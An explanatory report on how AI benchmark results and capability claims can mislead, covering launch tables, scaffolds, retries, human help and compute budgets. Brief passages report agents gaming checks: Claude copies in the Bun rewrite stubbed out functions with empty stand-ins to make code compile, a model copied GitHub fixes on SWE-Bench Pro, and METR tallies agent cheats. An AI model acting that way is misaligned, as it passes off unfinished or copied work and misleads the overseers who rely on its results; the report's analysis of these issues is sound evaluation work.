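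OpenAI's launch table and Artificial Analysis support opposite conclusions about whether Astra handles long texts better than Sol. In OpenAI's table, Astra beats Sol by 96.3% to 73.8% on the longest inputs in MRCR, a test in which a model must find one passage among several near-duplicates in a very long conversation. Artificial Analysis tests reasoning across long documents, and Astra scores lower than Sol there. Astra may well be better at finding passages and worse at reasoning about them, but the launch table shows only the improvement.

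Developers also change which tests they emphasise. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Fortune (2025) singled out its results on GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI had created to test professional work in fields such as law and accounting. Astra's table leaves out GDPval. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, presumably the economically weighted test on which Astra did worse. A benchmark can disappear from launch tables because it has saturated or because the new result was disappointing, and outsiders often can't tell which.

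The choice of rivals also matters. The only Google model in the table is Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the company's faster and cheaper line, and it has scores in only eight of the capability rows. The table includes no Meta model, although Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 beat Astra on the Intelligence Index. Fable 5.1, arguably Astra's strongest competitor, has no score in 18 of the 34 rows. One of the missing scores is for Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which Fable 5.1 led with 70 to Astra's 67. OpenAI may have prepared that row before the score was available, and the row does show two other Claude models slightly ahead of Astra.

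### Scaffolds, limits and prompts

The most misleading comparison is on ARC-AGI-3, where the table puts Astra's 99.9% in OpenAI's own scaffold next to Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. When both models use the standard scaffold, Astra's lead shrinks from 92 points to 55. OpenAI knew that the standard scaffold lowered Sol's score, because five weeks earlier it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which was about Sol.

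The same row lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, also with the standard scaffold. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its scaffold. Strands was testing its own product and could have tuned the scaffold to the games. But The Next Web notes that Nvidia, using its own scaffold, also got Opus 5 through every level. Most of the 70-point lead over Opus 5 may therefore come from the software around the models.

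Limits on computing can also widen the gap between models' scores. On a new set of 20 browser vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, a ratio of about 7. According to a footnote, Sol repeatedly hit the benchmark's 300-turn limit and scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, which cuts the ratio to 3.4. OpenAI also reports its own scores as the highest at any effort setting, and picking the best of several results inflates them a little. In ARC Prize's six runs of Astra in OpenAI's scaffold, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the highest score didn't come from the highest effort setting.

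On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code and follow each project's conventions. OpenAI's coding product includes a similar instruction, so customers get much the same benefit. The footnote mentions no equivalent for the other models, but Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5% on the main set to Astra's 53.3%.

### What counts as a failure

Fable's safeguards make it refuse some questions, and the scores in OpenAI's table reflect four different ways of handling this:

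| Benchmark | Treatment of refusals | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Fable 5 gets zero | What a user of Fable 5 would get |
| HealthBench Professional | Opus 5 answers in place of Fable 5.1 | A mixture of two models |
| ExploitGym | Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, replaces Fable | Something closer to the underlying ability |
| Three life-science tests | OpenAI leaves Fable out | Nothing |

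The zeros on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, come from Anthropic's launch table as Vellum describes it. Fable 5 scores 17.1% in that table and 17.4% in OpenAI's, so the same rule probably applies in both. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, but some of the gain could come from safeguards that interrupt less often. Each treatment is defensible for some purpose, but because one table uses all of them, the Fable columns don't describe a consistent product or level of ability.

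### Edits after the launch

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI kept changing its figures after publication. The Next Web lists five altered metrics. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, Fable 5.1's reported score went from 87.8% to 78% and then 83%, while a copy of the page from 5 September gives 87.8%. These percentages fit a set of 41 problems, with Fable 5.1's score changing from 36 correct answers to 32 and then 34. Astra's 97.6% would be 40 correct answers. Even if Astra solved the same 36 problems as Fable 5.1 plus four more, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight.

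Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy called the changes "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. The evidence fits haste at least as well as manipulation, because two of Anthropic's health scores went up and three of the five altered metrics have their original values in the 5 September copy.

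### When independent indexes disagree

Independent testers also have to choose benchmarks, and their choices can reverse a ranking:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 66 | 61 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 | 162 |

Much of Astra's lead on the ECI comes from mathematics, where Lee found that it set a record of 170. None of the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index is devoted to mathematics. Neither index is wrong, but OpenAI could cite one and Anthropic the other, each truthfully saying that an independent tester ranked its model first.

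Changing the tests can also hide progress. Artificial Analysis later rebuilt its index with harder tasks and more private questions, and its *GPT-6 Astra* now gives the model 57 instead of 61. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the new GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, 5 points above its predecessor. Someone who compared that with September's 61 would see a gain of only one point.

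### How far behind are open models?

Benchmark choice also affects estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. A May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how many months passed between a closed model first reaching each of a series of scores and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. By this method, open models were recently 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

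Gaming could explain the difference. If developers of open models train on public questions, or on close imitations of them, those models will seem to have caught up more than they have. But several other things could produce the same pattern:

- The two groups of benchmarks test different skills. The private group includes all three reasoning benchmarks, while the public group includes older tests of knowledge and school mathematics. Open models may simply be weaker at unfamiliar problems.
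- To keep private questions secret, some testers run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies. Faulty hosting can lower the scores.
- Some closed developers may have had an advantage on private tests. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, and ARC Prize has to send its semi-private questions through companies' servers.
- Testers usually run more closed models than open ones. This gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score, and a good open model may go untested for months.
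- Many of the older public scores come from the developers themselves, who used varying settings.

With only about 110 data points, the analysis can't separate these causes. A better test would compare open and closed models on new private questions written to match a public benchmark.

Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the ECI. But at a steady 14 points a year, the ECI's recent trend, 8 points would take about seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The mismatch may arise because a sudden jump by a closed model widens the gap in points immediately, while the gap in months grows only as time passes. So the difference between the estimates of four months and 8 to 10 months may be due as much to converting scores into time as to gaming.

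### How much gaming adds

Ho and colleagues looked for gaming directly. They classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had published a score on it. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from nine reported benchmarks and once from ten unreported ones. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard.

Capability came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. At the paper's main estimate of progress, 0.55 units a year, that is

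0.12 / 0.55 = 0.22 years, or about 2.6 months

The paper calls it a sixth of a year, or two months. That matches the faster rate of 0.689 units a year that the paper estimates for the period after April 2024 (0.12 / 0.689 = 0.17 years).

To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks at random and checked how often a gap that large appeared. The p-value averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale, so the study found no significant evidence of gaming.

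It didn't find evidence that gaming is negligible, though. A p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.3 or 0.4 units, or seven to nine months of progress. The result does count against a difference of several years. Even 0.12 units is about 3 points on the ECI, more than the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1, so an effect too small to matter for the long-run trend could still determine first place.

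The method also can't detect some kinds of gaming. Its formula estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores, so if every model gained equally from gaming, the reported benchmarks would look easier. Only gaming that helps some models more than others would show up, and averaging could hide heavy gaming by one developer. Developers may also train for benchmarks they never report, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the study and employs two of its five authors.

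### Who pays for a test and who holds it

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems were supposed to be new and unpublished. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch AI, which built it, to keep this quiet until the day of the o3 announcement. A contractor for Epoch complained publicly that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

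A written promise not to train on the test would have left other advantages in place. A developer that holds the questions can still choose among several versions of a model by their scores, adjust the scaffold, or write similar practice problems.

Epoch later disclosed the arrangement and kept some solutions from OpenAI to check for an unfair advantage. The publicly released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That doesn't prove OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model, computing budget and problem set all differed from those in the announcement. By September 2026, access no longer seemed decisive. In OpenAI's own launch table, Claude Fable 5 beat Sol on the hardest FrontierMath problems by 87.8% to 83.0%, although Anthropic had no part in the arrangement.

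Developers have even more control over tests they build themselves. Five of the capability rows in Astra's table come from OpenAI's internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't rerun. Reuel and Hardy complained that OpenAI's documentation for its hallucination test didn't give the number of questions. But internal tests can have advantages. OpenAI built its set of recent browser vulnerabilities because models might have learned about older ones in training.

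### Leaving out good results

A developer may also omit a test because its model does too well. A high score on designing pathogens or breaking into computers could attract regulators, or people who want to misuse the model. Omitting the score makes the model look less capable than it is. OpenAI, by contrast, published Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, even though the released version refuses such tasks.

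Outsiders can't easily fill the gaps in launch tables. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 5 a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so running that benchmark on the public model wouldn't measure Fable's own ability. An empty cell can mean that a model did badly, that it refused, that nobody tested it, or that its developer preferred not to publish how well it did.

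## Unreported software, computing and human help behind a result

Some of the best-known claims about AI progress describe a single achievement, such as a rewritten program or a new proof, and credit it to a model. The model rarely did everything itself. It had software around it and perhaps hundreds of tries, and people usually chose the task and stepped in when something went wrong. Leaving out this help makes the model look more capable on its own than it is. Each kind of help makes a different claim false if nobody mentions it:

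| Kind of help | Example | Claim that would be false without mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Web search, running code | The model worked out the answer from what it knew |
| Scaffold | Memory, several agents sharing the work | Anyone with this model would get this result |
| Repeated attempts | A hundred tries at one proof | The model usually solves such problems |
| Automatic checking | A test suite, a proof checker | The model can tell when it is right |
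| Human choice of problem | Picking a question that suits the model | The model can solve typical problems in the field |
| Human hints | Suggesting a method | The model had the key idea |
| Human repair | Fixing a gap or a bug | The model's work was ready to use |
| Human selection of the answer | Keeping the best of ten drafts | The model's answer was right |

Access to a single tool, such as the internet, can inflate a model's benchmark score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents a repaired version of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. A leading model had copied the projects' own fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351, so it could do about two-thirds of them without copying.

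### Ten tries at one task

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. Its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
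| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

The 65% counts as an ability to solve the task only if a person or program can recognise a correct answer. A user who can't tell ten answers apart has to pick one, and will be right 10% of the time. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, so one correct proof among ten attempts is as good as a proof on the first try, even though a best-of-N score is partly luck.

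Most checkers are less reliable than Lean. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, and an agent whose attempts are each correct with probability p = 0.1 submits the first program that passes. Within ten attempts, it will submit a correct program 55% of the time, a wrong one 25% of the time, and nothing in the remaining fifth of cases.

The formula also exaggerates the gain if the attempts aren't independent or if tasks differ in difficulty. A model with a 20% chance of solving each of half the tasks and no chance on the others averages 10% per attempt, but ten attempts solve only 45% of the tasks. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks partly fit this pattern, since it passed some every time and failed others every time.

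The cost of a result should include failed attempts. If an agent succeeds on 10% of attempts, each attempt costs $5, and the agent stops at its first success, a solved task costs $50 on average. Someone who saw only the successful attempt would think it cost $5. Repeated attempts can also create a false trend. If one report counts single attempts and the next counts a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the same model's score can rise from 10% to 65%. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed budget buys more attempts and can solve more tasks, which is real progress but not an improvement in the model.

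### The same model in different scaffolds

Several 2026 studies kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents respect a software project's constraints, and *GameLogicBench* (2026) has agents program video game behaviour. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reran 15 simulated customer-service tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used 50 command-line tasks and also quotes a comparison from the paper that introduced the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark.

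| Source | Model | Scaffolds | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ANCHOR* | GPT-5.4-Mini | 2 | 30.8% and 58.5% |
| *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | GPT-4o | 4 | 40% and 67% |
| *GameLogicBench* | Qwen-3.8-Max | 3 | 26% and 44% |
| Vats and Golev | MiniMax M2.5 | 3 | 38% and 46% |
| Vats and Golev, quoting Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 52.1% and 57.8% |
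| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3 | 48% and 50% |

The largest gaps are not typical, and chance accounts for some of them. GPT-4o's 27-point gap is a difference of four tasks out of 15, and a single run on that test had a random error of about 13 points. In *ANCHOR*, changing the scaffold moved GLM-5.1's score by only half a point.

No scaffold suited every model. In *ANCHOR*, Cline lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's score by nearly 28 points but raised those of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-3.5-Flash by 10.5 and 14.1. GPT-5.3-Codex did best in the other scaffold, OpenCode, while GPT-5.4 did best in Cline among the models tested in both. Which model is best at these tasks therefore depends on the scaffold.

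Scaffolds often change the cost more than the score. Vats and Golev counted tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that companies charge for. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another scaffold, Goose, and scored 2 points higher with one model and 8 points higher with the other. The true ratio may be smaller, because Goose's total works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. That is implausibly low for an agent that normally rereads its instructions and the conversation so far on every turn. Vats and Golev list differences in how tokens were counted as a possible cause of the gap.

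Other studies also found large differences in cost. In the Terminal-Bench 2.0 comparison, one scaffold used about 65 times as many input tokens as the other. *GameLogicBench* found that some set-ups with the same solve rate cost up to 25 times as much as others. Its best set-up solved 53% of the tasks and cost 123 times as much as one that solved 32%. Dan and colleagues found that changing the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy for open-weight models.

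Many comparisons change the model and the scaffold together. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research skills, warns that scaffold comparisons mean little unless web access, budgets and prompts are the same. It ran GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, so its results can't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Dan and colleagues used the same two products for their leading entries. Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired benchmark in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% in Codex. That comparison is directly useful to a customer choosing between the whole products, but it is weaker evidence about the models.

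### Rewriting Bun and Copilot

Bun is a popular program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many memory errors. The translation took 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes nearly every kind of help in the table at the start of this section, so a headline saying that Claude rewrote Bun in 11 days would be roughly true but would leave out that help.

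Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to convert typical patterns of code. He read through the resulting guides and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. The scaffold then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once, with two copies reviewing each piece of new code. Within minutes of the first full run, the copies were running version-control commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, when told to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the instructions each time and spent most of the 11 days reading output and looking for problems. He preferred to fix the process that generated the code rather than the code itself, so most of the human repairs were to the scaffold.

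Automatic checking was essential to the rewrite, and Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The Rust version passed the whole suite on every platform, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running. The rewrite still broke 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team fixed. In one case, a necessary step was inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from release builds, so the step ran in testing but not in the finished program.

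The 11 days cover only the work up to merging the code. Eight weeks after the merge, the Rust version had been through 11 rounds of security review and was still available to the general public only as a preview. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so few outsiders could have done the same at the time. The result is still significant. Claude Code switched to the new version in June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed.

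GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Its promotional post credited "just one engineer and a team of agents", which Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls true only in a narrow sense. The engineer, Stephen Toub, drove the project, but teammates reviewed the work and connected the new code to other programming languages. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes a more careful claim from Toub (2026), *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, that a single developer "primarily" completed the project.

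The headline leaves out those colleagues, but it could also make the lead engineer's share look too large. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the project took about three weeks of Toub's time and $120,000 in tokens. Someone who assumed that one engineer had worked on it for all 14.5 weeks would underestimate how much the agents did. As with Bun, existing tests ran against the new code throughout. These tests mattered more because, as Jovanović points out, no human read all of the new code.

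Both projects were well suited to AI. Engineer's Codex explains that an existing program acts as a specification for its own rewrite, whereas a new program often has no clear test of success. Fast rewrites are therefore weak evidence that agents could design new software equally fast. The estimated time savings are also uncertain, because neither project had a comparison team working without AI. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year, and Toub thinks a whole team would have needed a year or two. Sumner adds that the team would never have attempted the port without AI.

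In another port, a developer directed the agents more closely, using hundreds of small prompts. The developer moved part of the Ladybird web browser to Rust, about 25,000 lines in two weeks, and called the work "human-directed, not autonomous code generation" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is about 1,800 lines a day, compared with 49,000 for Bun a few months later. Better models may explain some of the difference, but Sumner also ran far more agents at once and left more decisions to them.

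Success stories like these don't show how often such projects fail, because teams that abandon an AI rewrite have little reason to announce it. Microsoft has published a more useful record from the team that maintains .NET, its software platform, which began giving tasks to Copilot's coding agent in May 2025. According to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev, the team accepted 535 of the 878 sets of changes the agent submitted over ten months. That is 61%, but the summary gives a success rate of 67.9%, probably because it leaves out submissions still under review.

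The agent succeeded on 84.7% of clean-up tasks but only 54.5% of tasks meant to make the software faster. Its success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team wrote proper setup instructions. The experiment lasted ten months, so better models may explain part of the rise. To the extent that the instructions caused the rise, the early rate understated what the agent could do, and the improvement was partly due to the team's work.

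### Solved problems and found papers

Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them still unsolved. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) reports his explanation that "open" on the site means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers, but in October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces Weil's claim to the mathematician Mark Sellke, who had written that the problems were "listed as open".

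Weil's claim left out the work of the mathematicians who had already solved the problems. Weil later deleted the post, but GPT-5 had still shown a useful ability by finding papers that the keeper of the list had missed. The post also gave no total for the problems GPT-5 had looked into, and ten finds out of 20 searches would be much more impressive than ten out of 600. Careful researchers can also mistake a solved problem for an open one. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, had to remove one problem from an earlier version of its list after a review showed that the answer was already in the literature.

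Within three months of this episode, AI had done more than look up existing proofs. In January 2026, AI systems solved Erdős problem 728, and nobody has found an earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first recognised Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously. An appendix describes the human involvement. The problem's wording on the website was vague, and it was unclear what Erdős had intended. Some people believed that the AI's second output relied on a human's mathematical observation, but Barreto, one of the participants, clarified that it did not. The proof was in Lean, and the paper's author used ChatGPT to turn it into readable prose.

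Humans gave no mathematical hints and didn't repair the proof, but they helped with the steps before and after it. It is accurate to say that AI proved the result autonomously, but false to say that it took the problem from Erdős's question to a published paper on its own. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls the problem minor and says it was solved with known methods. Many other results involved more human help. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts more than 100 cases with a "significant" human contribution on a community wiki of AI work on Erdős problems.

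Reports of single proofs also leave out failures, which a study of a whole set of problems can count. *From Solvers to Research* describes a study in which Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Of the 13 it addressed, eight turned out to have solutions in the literature, and its solutions to the other five seemed new. (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* puts the number of new solutions at four.) Less than 1% of the problems yielded a new solution, and human experts had to evaluate the candidates because Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary language.

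*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) fixed more of the conditions in advance. It consisted of 68 open problems that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. It allowed $300 of computing per problem and required formal verification of every solution. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. If Astra used its whole budget on all 68 problems, each solution cost about $10,000.

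A month earlier, OpenAI had released Astra's results on ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. The proofs establish that the results are correct, but not how many other problems the model tried. The score of two out of 68 also isn't an upper limit on Astra's ability, because it might have solved more with a larger budget or an expert's guidance.

Some systems now choose their own problems. AutoMath, described in *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026), searches for open problems, attempts them and sends apparent successes to separate checking stages. A person still has to check the final claim. AutoMath may pick problems it is likely to solve, so its successes don't represent mathematics as a whole any better than successes on problems people choose. But it keeps a registry of everything it attempts, so its users can count the failures.

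### When the assisted system is the right thing to measure

People also work with tools and colleagues. We don't think less of engineers when a compiler catches their mistakes, or of mathematicians when a referee spots a gap, so it seems unfair to judge AI only by what a model can do alone. Both *GameLogicBench* and Vats and Golev recommend treating a model and its scaffold as one unit. A company planning to port an old program should care about what Claude can do with a good test suite and an experienced engineer, which a test of the model alone would understate.

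This is a good reason to measure assisted systems, as long as whoever reports the result says what assistance the system had. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, and an engineer who knew the program less well might have missed problems that he caught. Comparisons with people also need matching conditions. If an agent gets web search and ten checked attempts while a human expert gets one attempt without the internet, a higher score doesn't show that the agent is better at the task.

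An assisted system can improve over time because the model gets better, because the scaffold does, or because people learn how to brief it, as the .NET team did. Forecasters should distinguish between these causes, even if employers may not need to, because a team can write its missing instructions only once, and that gain is weak evidence of how fast the next model will improve.

An assisted result is poor evidence for claims about what AI can do without supervision. An expert watched the Bun port for most of its 11 days, so it doesn't show what 64 copies of Claude would have produced without supervision. But the assisted system is the right one to test when estimating how much harm a malicious user could do, because that user can also add tools, retries and expert help.

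## Abilities that testing fails to draw out

A model can look more capable than it is if it gets undisclosed help, or less capable if it gets too little help. A pass usually shows that the model can do the task, provided it didn't cheat or remember the answer. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have failed to draw it out, a problem researchers call under-elicitation.

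METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, shows how much the set-up can matter. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon in several ways:

| Set-up | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own Codex scaffold | Under 1 hour |
| METR's scaffold (the standard estimate) | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| METR's scaffold, leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
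| METR's scaffold, counting cheats as successes | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| METR's scaffold, with both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

The Codex figure is preliminary because METR couldn't run that scaffold on exactly the same tasks. Even so, the developer's own product did surprisingly worse, and METR suspects that OpenAI designed it for different kinds of work. The other figures all fall within the standard estimate's confidence interval (75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). METR found the seven faulty tasks by reviewing failed runs, a method that can only raise the estimate. Leaving those tasks out raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%, so the faults lowered both models' estimates without affecting the relative gain from one to the other.

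Short access periods make all of these problems harder to fix. METR first received a version of the model on 4 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally restart its testing. It sent OpenAI a draft report two days later, which left little time to improve a scaffold or study failures. Some testers get no early access at all. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

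### Gains after training

People have long found ways to get more out of a model without training a new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods such as connecting a model to a web browser, asking it to reason step by step, and choosing the best of many answers. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each one into a compute-equivalent gain:

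CEG = C′ / C

The gain from improving a trained model can be measured by how many times as much computing it would take to train a model that does equally well without the improvement. For example, researchers gave a small model called Toolformer extra training in using a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing. The gain on those tests was more than 20, and the extra training took only about 0.1% as much computing as the original training.

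Most of the improvements in the review raised performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains were also often narrow. For example, a calculator may improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would, but not improve its translation at all.

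These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because developers have built many of the methods into their models. Reasoning models, for instance, work step by step without being asked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the best outside scaffolds had their largest advantage over a basic one on SWE-bench in late 2024, when they raised the success rate by almost 40%. The gap later began to narrow. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the benchmark was saturating.

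### Larger computing budgets

Most tests of agents stop each attempt after a fixed amount of computing, often measured in tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits for six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They also let the agents summarise long histories and submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain over the usual published budget, or over the top of the range where budgets vary:

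| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The usual budgets on the two software benchmarks were already large, so the tiny gains there don't show that budgets are unimportant. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is small, but a much larger one still made almost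 no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

Some of these scores were achieved under lenient conditions. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, and in half the runs they told the agent whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent resubmit raised its score by 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 points without it. Users who don't already know the answer can't give such feedback, so the scores with feedback overstate what those users would get.

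Small token budgets reduce agents' performance most on long tasks. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, the best models' estimated 80% time horizon (the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time) rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

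Among models released over the previous year, horizons also grew about 60% faster with the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. AISI had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months with the small budget, and growth 60% faster would mean doubling about every 2.9 months.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, finds no consistent trend in how much newer models gain per token, but it does find that they score higher and can use larger token budgets. A budget that was ample for older models may therefore be too small for newer ones. MIRI also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times as much computing during the test to match the original's performance. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the test budget improves performance about as much as a fivefold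 increase in training. Most of the methods in the 2023 review exceeded roughly that gain.

Testers can check whether a token budget is too small by seeing whether scores are still rising when the tokens run out. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have raised the model's scores much on METR's tasks.

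### When 20% becomes 45%

Suppose that a model attempts 100 tasks. With $1 of computing per task it solves 20, and with $10 it solves 45.

The 20% score is the right one for a user who will spend only $1 per task, but the model can do some of the other 80 tasks, since it scores 45% at $10 per task. If $10 is practical, as it would be for most professional work, 45% is the better measure of capability. It is still a lower bound, because the model might solve some of the remaining 55 tasks with a larger budget or a better scaffold. If the score kept rising by 25 points for every tenfold increase in budget, it would reach 70% at $100, though the curve could flatten before then.

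The extra successes are expensive. At the smaller budget, 20 solutions cost at most $100, or $5 each. Continuing with the 80 unsolved tasks yields 25 more for up to another $720, or about $29 each. Reporting the 45% without the budget hides this difference.

The choice of budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. Suppose that last year's model solved 10% of the tasks for $1 each and 20% for $10 each:

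| | $1 per task | $10 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 10% | 20% |
| This year's model | 20% | 45% |
| Gain (points) | 10 | 25 |

Both gains are valid measures of progress. Comparing last year's 10% with this year's 45% would show a 35-point gain, but part of it comes from spending more.

### Refusals and agents that give up

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which can lower their test scores without removing the underlying ability. In hacking tests, a refusal normally counts as a failure. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 cybersecurity tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%.

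Blocked attempts make a model's score uncertain in the same way that cheating does. If a filter stops 30% of a model's attempts and the model passes 60% of the rest, its score without the filter would have been between 42%, if every blocked attempt had failed, and 72%, if every one had passed.

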